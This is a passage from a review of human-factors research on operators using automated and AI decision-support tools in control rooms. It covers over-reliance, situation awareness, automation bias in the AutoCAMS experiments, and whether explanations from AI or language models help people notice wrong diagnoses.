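The group with the tool scored significantly lower on the SPAM measure of situation awareness, but the groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten SART self-ratings of awareness. We would expect this if people lose some awareness without realising it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the tool's users relied on it too much, and that people who work through the procedures take longer but understand the situation better.

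Some of the other data fit this explanation. Abbas and colleagues found that the group with the tool opened fewer of the detailed plant displays, and eye tracking showed that this group looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. The researchers take the smaller number of displays as a sign that the tool let people act early and kept the task simple. People would also open fewer displays if they had stopped gathering evidence for themselves. The researchers write in their abstract that the tool increased situation awareness, but in their results the tool's users scored lower on both SPAM and SART.

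The difference in SPAM scores is less reliable than it looks, because the first two questions differed between the groups. For the first question, the researchers asked people without the tool which of two alarms they should verify first, and why. They asked the tool's users, "What is the AI decision support system about?" For the second, people without the tool had to say why an alarm had gone off and what they intended to do, while the tool's users had to say what its suggestion concerned, and whether it was clear what they should do and why. After acting, everyone answered the same third question, about what would now change in the system and why.

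The timing of the questions also differed. Most participants answered around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tool's users instead answered right after specific actions, and their first question could come as early as the second minute. Someone without the tool, first questioned around the sixth minute, had watched the fault develop for longer and had more to say about it. The observers also knew who had the tool, because they had to ask the right version of each question, and this knowledge may have influenced their scoring.

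Mietkiewicz and colleagues label the three questions monitoring, planning and intervention. The tool's users scored significantly lower on monitoring, but the two groups' questions were worded differently, which could explain the whole difference. Planning scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), and people without the tool also had to explain the alarm in that question. The intervention question appears to have been worded the same for both groups, and the tool's users again scored significantly lower. This is the most worrying result in the trial, because these users had just changed something in the plant and were worse at saying what the change would do. Operators who can't predict the effect of an action also can't use that action to check a diagnosis.

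Another result counts against over-reliance as the explanation. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who acknowledged the tool's suggestions more often tended to score higher on SPAM, as did those whose settings were closer to the values it recommended. If relying on the tool lowered awareness, these participants should have scored lowest. Perhaps the more capable students both followed the advice and understood it. But the wording of the questions may be responsible here too, since people who had read the suggestions carefully would do better on questions about them. These are exploratory correlations from a long list, so they can't settle the matter.

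The trial didn't test participants after taking the tool away, so at most it shows lower awareness during use. We don't know whether the tool's users would have handled a fourth fault alone any worse than the other group, or whether they had learned less about the plant. Both groups were also new to the plant and had only about an hour's training. Working operators have years of knowledge, which might protect their awareness, or which they might stop using. Among the participants whom Abbas and colleagues examined individually, those more familiar with the industry tended to prefer the written procedures, which suggests that experienced operators might use such a tool differently from the start. A two-hour session also can't show what happens to operators' knowledge over months.

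### Did the tool reduce the workload?

Workload is relevant to understanding because a main hope for these tools is that they will free people to think, as the autopilot did for Bainbridge's pilots in an emergency. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that their tool noticeably reduced workload, but their data give little support for this.

The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The groups did not differ significantly in the overall index (p = 0.59), mental demand or effort. Only frustration was significantly lower with the tool (p = 0.04 or 0.02, depending on the test). The researchers made seven comparisons, one for each rating and one for the index. If the tool had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about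 a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of at least one p value below 0.05.

Their other evidence is that the tool's users had a lower heart rate. The difference was borderline, with p values of 0.05 and 0.09, and came from smartwatch data on 14 people in one group and 17 in the other. Abbas and colleagues also found higher skin conductance in the group with the tool, which can indicate greater arousal. The tool may well have made the job less frustrating, but there is no good evidence that it left people with more attention for the plant. If it did, they don't seem to have used it to open more displays.

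### The lumberjack effect

A single trial with students can't show whether tools generally have this effect. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 studies that had each compared different degrees of automation on the same task. Each study also had to measure either how people performed when the automation unexpectedly failed or their situation awareness before the failure.

The results showed that people with a higher degree of automation performed better and had less work as long as the automation functioned. When it failed, they performed worse than people who had worked with less automation, and they had lower situation awareness. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, illustrates it with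 a navigation aid for surgeons. A more automated aid should make the surgeon faster and more accurate while it works, but leave the surgeon worse off if it makes an error.

Woods's example of the chip designer shows one way this could happen. A person who has seen only the machine's conclusion has to redo the analysis when the machine fails, usually with less time.

Combining studies makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of one task or one group of students, but it doesn't make the tasks more realistic. Wickens and colleagues accept that the 18 studies included few real operators in complex settings, because few such data existed in 2013. Laboratory tasks may exaggerate the effect because participants often learn them in about an hour and the automation often fails unpredictably. Control-room operators can learn, for example, that a tool does badly during start-up and watch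 it more carefully then.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the behaviour of an entire nuclear plant. They tested the plant's pressure relief system with the help of a computerised procedure system, using a manual version and three degrees of automation.

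The crews' situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning also found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures. They concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the model. Their main objection was that the simulated fault was in the plant, where a valve in the pressure relief system failed to close, while the procedure system kept working correctly. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself fails, for instance by recommending a wrong step or leaving out a critical fact. It would not be surprising if a working aid helped people manage a fault in the plant, or at least did no harm.

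This objection seems right, and it limits what we can learn about AI tools from the experiment. The nuclear crews never had to recognise wrong guidance, whereas the experiments with the space capsule simulation included wrong diagnoses from the aid. Still, it is useful to know that more automation didn't make these crews worse at handling plant faults, because operators spend far more time dealing with those while their tools work than dealing with faults in the tools. The two kinds of fault can also be hard to separate. For example, a stuck flow meter at the formaldehyde plant would be a plant fault that also made the tool's diagnosis wrong.

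The two sides also disagree about whether Jamieson and Skraaning, who asked crews which plant parameters were important, measured situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so they think the questionnaire partly measures general knowledge of the plant. They would have preferred a method like SAGAT, with questions about the parameters' actual values as the failure developed.

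The questionnaire probably does measure general knowledge, but that can't fully explain the result. The crews' general knowledge presumably stayed much the same across the degrees of automation, so if the questionnaire had measured only that, the scores should have stayed the same too. Something about the more automated versions seems to have helped crews recognise which parameters mattered. A procedure system might do this by showing them what it checks at each step. That would improve one part of an operator's mental model, but it is little evidence about whether the crews could have given the pressure at that moment.

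A simpler problem with the findings of no effect is the small sample. Wickens and colleagues note that each condition had only eight crews, and crews may differ a lot. If the same eight crews work under two conditions, a standard statistical test will reliably detect a difference only when it is very large, roughly larger than the amount by which that difference typically varies from crew to crew. The researchers could easily have missed a moderate decline in failure handling. This problem doesn't apply to the rise in situation awareness, which they did detect. They also didn't measure performance on the routine task, so the experiment can't show whether automation brought the benefit that the model also predicts.

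The crews' own opinions fit the lumberjack model better. They reported more trouble with being "out of the loop", or losing touch with what the system was doing, as the degree of automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports less weight because performance had not suffered. Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more weight because the questions about being out of the loop came closest to what the model is about.

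The formaldehyde students' self-ratings therefore missed a loss that SPAM apparently detected, while the nuclear crews' self-ratings showed a loss that the other measures did not. Experience may be one reason. A licensed operator knows what it is like to follow a process closely and can notice when they are following it less closely, whereas a student new to the plant has nothing to compare with. The crews may also simply have disliked the more automated versions. We can't tell whether their unease was justified without a test in which the procedure system itself fails.

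Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts before this experiment. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists automation experiments from 1997 onwards, most of them at the Halden research simulator in Norway. One slide shows that a handheld device's effect on how well people understood the process depended significantly on their role in the crew. This is a problem for any rule that links the degree of automation to understanding. A tool may help the person who uses it to investigate a fault, while a colleague who used to do that work loses track of the process. The formaldehyde trial could not have detected this, because each participant worked alone.

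Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question is open, which seems fair. The combined laboratory studies give good reason to expect that people who leave more of the work to automation will cope less well when it fails. The nuclear experiment gives some reason to doubt that more automation must reduce experienced crews' understanding while the automation is working. These findings could both be true, though neither shows what happens when a licensed crew receives a plausible but wrong diagnosis from a tool that has been right for months.

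### Tools built on language models

No published simulator trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well working operators in nuclear plants, electricity grids, process plants or air traffic control understand their system when a language model advises them. Developers have mostly tested the tools' answers, as Shyalika and colleagues and Mylonas and colleagues did. Such tests can show that a tool deserves some trust, but they involve no operators, so they can't measure its effect on operators' understanding. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) continued the research on control room operators with a 41-participant study of AI-based decision support, but they studied physiological signs such as heart rate and pupil size.

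The older results apply only partly to language models. The formaldehyde tool displayed its suggestion whether or not anyone wanted it, and the nuclear procedure system guided crews through steps they already knew. With a language model, much depends on what the operator asks. An operator who asks what else could cause a low nitrogen flow gets a list of possibilities to check against the instruments, and may learn something about the plant. If the operator asks only what to do next, the answer is a suggestion much like the ones the formaldehyde students received.

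## Why do operators accept a wrong diagnosis they could have checked?

An operator who doesn't know the plant well may not be able to tell that a diagnosis is wrong. But people also follow wrong diagnoses when they know enough to catch them, can check the evidence in a few clicks, and have been warned to do so. Researchers in Berlin have found this repeatedly with AutoCAMS, the space capsule simulation Manzey and colleagues used to compare three diagnostic aids.

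Following a wrong diagnosis is a commission error. Automation bias can also lead to omission errors, in which people do nothing about a fault because the tool hasn't raised an alarm. Researchers often trace both to complacency, which means monitoring or checking automation too little. In these experiments, they measure complacency by counting the instrument readings that people look at, and they don't mean the word as a reproach.

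### One wrong diagnosis after eighteen right ones

AutoCAMS makes such counting easy because it hides tank levels, gas flows and recent trends until the operator clicks on them. Each reading then appears for ten seconds, and the computer logs the click. Nine faults can occur, each with its own symptoms. Two readings are enough to confirm the simplest diagnoses, while others take three or four. The hardest faults resemble each other, so the operator has to take two readings, carry out two test actions and see how the system responds. Operators also have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

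In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to find and manage the faults by hand. The next day, 14 worked without an aid throughout, while three other groups of 14 each used one of the three aids. The researchers told these three groups that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours, then misdiagnosed the 19th.

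In groups of 14 students, six followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only diagnosed (42.9%), seven when it also listed actions (50%) and five when it also carried them out (35.7%). The fault wasn't especially difficult, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly. The differences between the three aids were not significant, but groups this small can reveal only a large difference.

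Two hours with the aid had not made the students forget how to diagnose faults either. When the researchers took it away for the last 40 minutes, the students diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had before using it, and faster. Yet 18 of the 42 had failed to use this ability when the aid gave them a wrong answer. Only manual control seemed to suffer. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range, while those who had kept doing this by hand improved.

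In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants also supervised a simulated process with the help of an aid. After working perfectly for several trials, the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. People whose aid disappeared took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. This would make sense if people look for a diagnosis themselves when the aid gives none, but see no need to look when it gives a wrong one.

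### Checks that people skipped and checks that failed

The students had mostly kept checking the aid's diagnoses, so a failure to check does not seem to explain why they accepted a wrong one. While the aid was right, they completed on average 93.5% of the steps needed to confirm its diagnoses, and this figure did not decline significantly over the two hours. They did gradually stop opening readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. Manzey and colleagues regard this as sensible, since it saved effort without making the check less conclusive.

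Students checked less when checking was harder. They completed 97.6% of the steps for diagnoses that needed two readings, 93.1% for those that needed three or four, and 91.1% for those that also needed test actions. For the hardest diagnoses, students whose aid carried out the repairs completed significantly fewer steps than the others. These students usually took the readings but left out the test actions. They didn't have to operate the system by hand after each diagnosis, and they seem to have got out of the habit of operating it beforehand too.

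These gaps are too small to explain why 43% of the aided students followed the wrong diagnosis. Only seven of those 18 students had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong.

In the log, students who would later follow the wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading, while the aid was right, as those who would reject it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error spent longer on each reading, and the others kept their usual pace. The successful students probably slowed down because they had noticed something odd, so the extra time may be a result of catching the error rather than what helped them catch it.

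Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what people had seen. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported its main results. In the experiment, 88 engineering students used the aid that also carried out repairs. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, and their answers show that they came to do so in three different ways.

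Six of the 11 had not opened all the readings they needed. This is complacency in its usual sense, and the natural remedy is to make checks easier to do or harder to skip. A tool could display the two or three decisive readings next to its diagnosis, and an explanation that names those readings might also make the check easier. The results on test actions suggest that designers should worry most about checks that require the operator to act on the plant. Operators will also be most reluctant to do these checks in a real plant, where a test action can have consequences.

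Four students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to check it, but could not correctly say what they had seen. Three reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared. By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had needed.

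Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and attribute it to a lack of attention. Only four students gave these answers, and they might have worked out what the flow must have been from the diagnosis they had just accepted, then reported that as a memory. But it is hard to see why they would have accepted the diagnosis if they had noticed the low flow and understood what it meant.

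Requiring operators to open more readings would not help people who make this error. A log of their clicks would also mislead an investigator, because it would show a complete check. A check that operators can't complete without using the value might help. For instance, the system could require them to enter the nitrogen flow and the flow that the diagnosis predicts before they confirm it. None of the AutoCAMS experiments described here tested this suggestion, and people can fill in forms inattentively too.

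**Discounting what one sees.** One student could report all the contradictory readings but had accepted the diagnosis anyway, and could not clearly explain why. Trusting the computer over the instruments in this way was the rarest error in this experiment, though it is perhaps the one people first imagine when they hear of automation bias.

Operators are sometimes right to trust the tool over an instrument, because sensors fail in AutoCAMS as they do in real plants, and a good diagnostic tool may correctly identify the instrument as the problem. An operator who sees a conflict needs a way to settle it, such as another instrument or a test action, and needs to feel able to act on the result. Woods described a bind in which operators are responsible for the outcome but hesitate to overrule the machine. That bind could easily lead operators in a control room to accept a wrong diagnosis. A student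 in a laboratory has much less to lose by overruling the tool, so this error may be more common in control rooms than in the experiment.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides the errors into two kinds to assign moral responsibility. In weak automation bias, people follow the tool without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it, which the philosophers think may amount to negligence. In strong automation bias, people know of the evidence and defer to the tool anyway. The four students who looked at the evidence without taking it in don't fit well into either category. They consulted it, so it would be harsh to call them negligent, but they apparently didn't know that it contradicted the tool, so they can't have knowingly deferred. If this error is as common among operators as among the students, investigators who ask only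 whether the operator checked will often reach the wrong conclusion.

### What people learn from a tool's failures

The second AutoCAMS experiment also tested whether it helps to have seen the aid fail before. Half of the students got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and another at the end, while the other half got one only at the end. Within each half, some students saw 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one and others saw 20.

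Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The difference was significant (p < 0.03), but with only 11 errors in total, we can't be confident about its size. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. If anything, the students who had never seen a failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses (three of 22) than after 5 (six of 22).

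Reichenbach and colleagues also asked students in the longer sessions to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But the students who had seen the failure kept checking even as their trust returned. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. A survey of how much operators trust a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

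One failure did what an explicit warning had not, but the effect of including failures in training depends on the kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed results from 23 engineering students who used an aid that raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a response. During training, the aid failed to raise the alarm for two out of ten faults in one group. The researchers told the other group that the aid could fail, but it never did during their training.

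The students who had experienced missed alarms in training watched the plant more closely than those who had only been told that the aid could miss a fault. While no alarm was on, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 in the other group. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of them missed it too, compared with 80% of the other group. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 18% and 22%, so experiencing one miss had taught the other group about as much as the training had taught the first.

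None of this made the students check diagnoses more. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, split almost equally between the groups. By then, every student had worked through at least two faults that the aid had missed. They had apparently learned that its alarms were unreliable but drew no conclusion about its diagnoses.

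Bahner and colleagues report that the reverse also holds. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to watch the plant more closely while the alarm was silent. The researchers reasonably consider this ability to tell a tool's functions apart desirable in itself, since it would also be a mistake to stop trusting a good diagnostic program because its alarm was faulty. But it means that trainers have to include failures of every function they want operators to check. A tool built on a language model may retrieve documents, diagnose faults and recommend actions in the same conversation, so trainers could have many kinds of failure to include.

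The proportion of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies a lot between these experiments, and so does the route they take to it:

| Experiment | People who faced the wrong diagnosis | Followed it | Of those, had opened every reading needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | about 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 1 (aided groups) | 42 | 43% | 61% |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 2 | 88 | 12.5% | 45% |

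The laboratory's earlier experiment had a rate of 21%. It isn't clear why the rates differ so much. The experiments used different versions of the aid and different training, and in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students had to pass a practical test of diagnosing by hand before they could take part. Half of them had also seen the aid fail. We therefore can't use these rates to estimate how often operators in a real plant would follow a wrong diagnosis. In each experiment, though, a substantial share of the errors came from participants who looked at the information needed to check the diagnosis but either didn't take it in or discounted it.

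Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Manzey and colleagues cite a later study in which pilots whose aid for dealing with icing was wrong did worse than pilots with no aid. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

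That conclusion looks too pessimistic given that errors fell from nine to two in the second AutoCAMS experiment. But two people still followed the wrong diagnosis, so the training did not entirely "prevent" the error. None of these experiments tested people months after the training, so the benefit may not last.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. This suggests that relieving operators of side tasks, such as the carbon dioxide log in AutoCAMS, would help. But removing side tasks may not be enough, since Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer in medical images.

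### When skipping a check makes sense

Complacency means checking too little, which implies a right amount of checking. In the AutoCAMS experiments, that amount was every reading needed to confirm the diagnosis. But a student in the first experiment who accepted every diagnosis without opening any readings would have diagnosed 18 of 19 faults correctly, or 95%, while the students who worked without an aid averaged about 91%.

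*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, found a similar benefit. When the aid was working properly, people who had it responded correctly to 88.67% of events, compared with 83.68% of the same events for people without it. Someone who relies on a good tool will usually do well, and each success gives them another reason to rely on it.

A simple calculation shows when a check is worth the trouble. It pays if

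p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the guidance is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss that the operator avoids by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the average benefit of one check.

Operators who stop checking a tool's diagnoses as it becomes more accurate may be lazy or overconfident, but they may also be making good use of their time. Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes 1 minute and reveals 60% of errors, and that following a wrong diagnosis wastes 60 minutes. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes on average, so it is worth making. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves 0.72 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes. With these numbers, checking saves time only if the tool's error rate is above 1 / (0.6 × 60), or about 2.8%.

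A value of 0.6 for d is plausible. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, 24 aided students rejected the wrong diagnosis, and 11 accepted it after opening everything they needed to check it. Even if all 24 had made a complete check, only 24 of the 35 complete checks (69%) would have revealed the error.

The formula also explains why people skip difficult checks. If a check requires test actions and takes 3 minutes instead of 1, the break-even error rate rises from 2.8% to 8.3%. Remedies for skipped checks work mostly by reducing c. Showing people the tool's failures makes them aware that p is not zero, and a check that forces them to use the readings might increase d.

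Wickens and colleagues recommend that a tool show when its confidence is lower, which would help people see that p varies. For example, the tool at the formaldehyde plant might give one diagnosis 99% confidence and another 76%. With the illustrative costs above, the operator should accept the first and check the second. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, and a tool can't account for a fault its builders never considered.

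The calculation doesn't fully describe how people behave. In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair order wasted perhaps a minute and a half, including the minute the failed repair took. With an error rate of 5% and the same value for d, a check would have saved less than 3 seconds on average, hardly enough time to open two readings. Yet the students completed more than 90% of the steps. They had instructions to check and presumably wanted to do the job properly. Psychologists debating the causes of automation bias also consider more than saving effort. Jovchevski and colleagues contrast the view that people use the tool as a mental shortcut with the view that they trust it too much. They cite evidence that a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted errors when all the data were easy to see, but mattered less when the data took effort to obtain.

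It leaves out even more as a guide to how people ought to behave. Most importantly, it ignores that the person who does the check may not be the one who suffers the loss. An operator spends a minute checking, while the plant's owners and neighbours bear most of the losses from an explosion. If a wrong diagnosis would do damage equivalent to 10,000 minutes of work, a one-minute check is worthwhile even if the tool is wrong only once in 6,000 times. An operator who mainly notices the lost minutes on an ordinary shift will stop checking long before the tool is that reliable. The owners could make checks part of the job and allow time for them, since they can't reasonably demand both a thorough check and the fastest possible response.

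The operator also doesn't know p. A tool that is wrong 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 diagnoses in a row right, which could make it seem nearly perfect. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even point of 2.8%, the operator would need to see more than 100 correct diagnoses in a row. Serious faults are rare in a well-run plant, so that could take years, and the developers may have changed the tool several times by then.

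Checks can also do harm, because an operator who misreads an instrument may reject a correct diagnosis. Suppose this happens in 2% of checks on correct guidance and wastes 60 minutes each time. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × 60 = 1.14 minutes per check. This reduces the benefit of the check from 1.8 minutes to 0.66, which is less than the time the check takes. However, the formula leaves out anything the operator may learn about the plant from a check that finds nothing wrong.

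Finally, the formula treats p and d as independent, and they may not be. An operator who checks a very reliable tool and keeps finding that the readings agree with it may come to expect agreement so strongly that they miss a contradiction. If so, improving the tool would reduce the value of a check in two ways, by making errors rarer and by making each one harder to notice. The AutoCAMS students showed no sign of this, since they did no worse after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. But 20 diagnoses in an afternoon are a weak test of what happens after a year with the same tool.

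## Do explanations help operators notice that the tool is wrong?

Explanations have often made people more willing to accept a tool's wrong answers, though they have helped in some cases. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly on members of the public answering quiz-like questions. Tools are made to give reasons in the hope that a wrong diagnosis will come with visibly bad ones, so that operators reject it. There is a fairly good theory of when explanations help.

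### Explaining the plant and explaining the tool

An AI tool can explain the plant or its own diagnosis. Suppose the nitrogen flow at the formaldehyde plant drops. A language model might explain the plant by reporting that the tank is losing pressure because the automatic nitrogen control has failed. If the operator asks how the tool reached this diagnosis, it might explain the diagnosis by listing the flow reading and the control setting as the inputs it weighted most.

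The explanation of the plant can be true while the explanation of the tool is false, or the reverse. If the control really has failed, but a note in last week's shift log about trouble with the control led the tool to this diagnosis, only the explanation of the plant is true. If the tool did rely on the flow reading and the control setting, but the flow meter is stuck and the control is fine, only the explanation of the tool is true.

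The operator can test the claim about the control by looking at the tank pressure or switching to manual, but no instrument in the control room shows how a language model weighed its inputs. A true explanation of the tool would still be useful, because it would show which readings the diagnosis depends on and therefore which instruments to double-check.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that explaining how an algorithm reached its decision helps people validate the algorithm, while practitioners need to know why a recommendation makes sense in their own work. This division is too simple for operators, who have to act on the guidance and also catch its errors. Knowing why a recommendation makes sense may not reveal an error, because a false diagnosis can also make perfect sense.

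People also confuse reasons that support an answer with an account of how the model reached it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses included a somewhat accurate account of how it had reached its answers. The step-by-step layout persuaded some of them and the cited sources persuaded others, though neither is evidence of what happened inside the model.

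### More agreement with right and wrong answers

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 308 US adults answer eight yes-or-no questions each, with help from an invented language model called Theta. The questions were hard, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

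The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column shows d′, Woods's signal-detection measure, calculated from these percentages. A higher d′ means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 |
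| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |

The negative values mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, which can happen on questions that most people get wrong. An explanation without sources raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost 5, so it mostly made people more willing to accept whatever Theta answered. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they modestly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources eliminated most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

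The best version depends on what the designer wants. When Theta was wrong half the time, people got the most final answers right, about 53%, with sources alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been correct about 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with an explanation as well. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore add the explanation, even though people would then accept more of Theta's wrong answers, and in a control room those few errors might cause most of the damage.

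Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real and mostly accurate, and links from language models aren't always.

Theta's explanations sometimes revealed its errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, Theta answered yes to the Brazil question but put Brazil's population at 213 million, just under half of the 430 million it gave for South America. The contradictions helped, but people still agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, and only three questions had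 them, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors planted in AI explanations. Each of 800 people saw one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short story, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none, so even the 39% includes some guesses.

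Omissions are probably the most worrying of these errors for an operator. A diagnosis that leaves out the one conflicting reading may look correct, and the operator has to know the plant well enough to notice what is missing. Omissions were also the most common error in the unaltered explanations from six models that Park and colleagues examined.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why explanations so often fail. An explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Most explanations researchers had tested described what influenced the AI, for instance by highlighting the words that led it to classify a film review as positive. A reader can agree that those words sound positive and still not know whether the review as a whole is positive.

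Their main example of a useful explanation is a path drawn through a maze. Solving a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the person rejects the answer and solves the maze alone. A person and an AI can then do better together than either would separately, even if the AI is weaker than the person.

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and none of these explanations clearly made the person and AI together do better than either alone. In the other five, the explanation allowed verification, and the person and AI together did better than either alone. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

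*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) made such predictions and tested them in five studies with 731 participants in total. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

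The researchers reasoned that people compare how much effort it takes to check a suggestion, do the task themselves or accept the suggestion. The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but it reduced these errors in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. An explanation that gave the path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because following it took so much work. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for each correct answer was 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

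In a small exploratory study, researchers coloured the suggested path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. This is encouraging, but software that can detect the crossing could also reject the path before anyone sees it. When plant software detects a conflict it can't resolve, it may similarly be able to mark the reading that doesn't fit the diagnosis.

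A plant diagnosis is harder to verify than a route through a maze. Instead of checking whether a route crosses a wall, the operator has to check whether an explanation violates a physical law or equipment limit, which requires knowing those laws and limits. A wrong explanation may not violate any of them. For example, a failed nitrogen control does cause a low flow reading, so an explanation blaming the control is physically plausible even when the real fault is a stuck flow meter. Fok and Weld call this problem "plausible but wrong".

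They also suggest a way around this. If the question is which of a maze's three exits is nearest, a drawn path to one exit doesn't answer it, but the shortest paths to all three would. They did not test this, but it should apply to diagnosis. An explanation of the low nitrogen flow could describe what the operator should see under each possible fault. If the automatic control has failed, the pressure should be falling and a switch to manual should restore the flow. If the supply has failed, the pressure should be falling and the switch should make no difference. If the flow meter is stuck, the pressure should hold steady. An operator could use this to identify the fault, whereas a list of reasons to believe in one fault would mainly be persuasive.

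### Tests on language models

More recent experiments mostly support the theory. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant passages, and the third had a language model's explanation of whether the answer was right.

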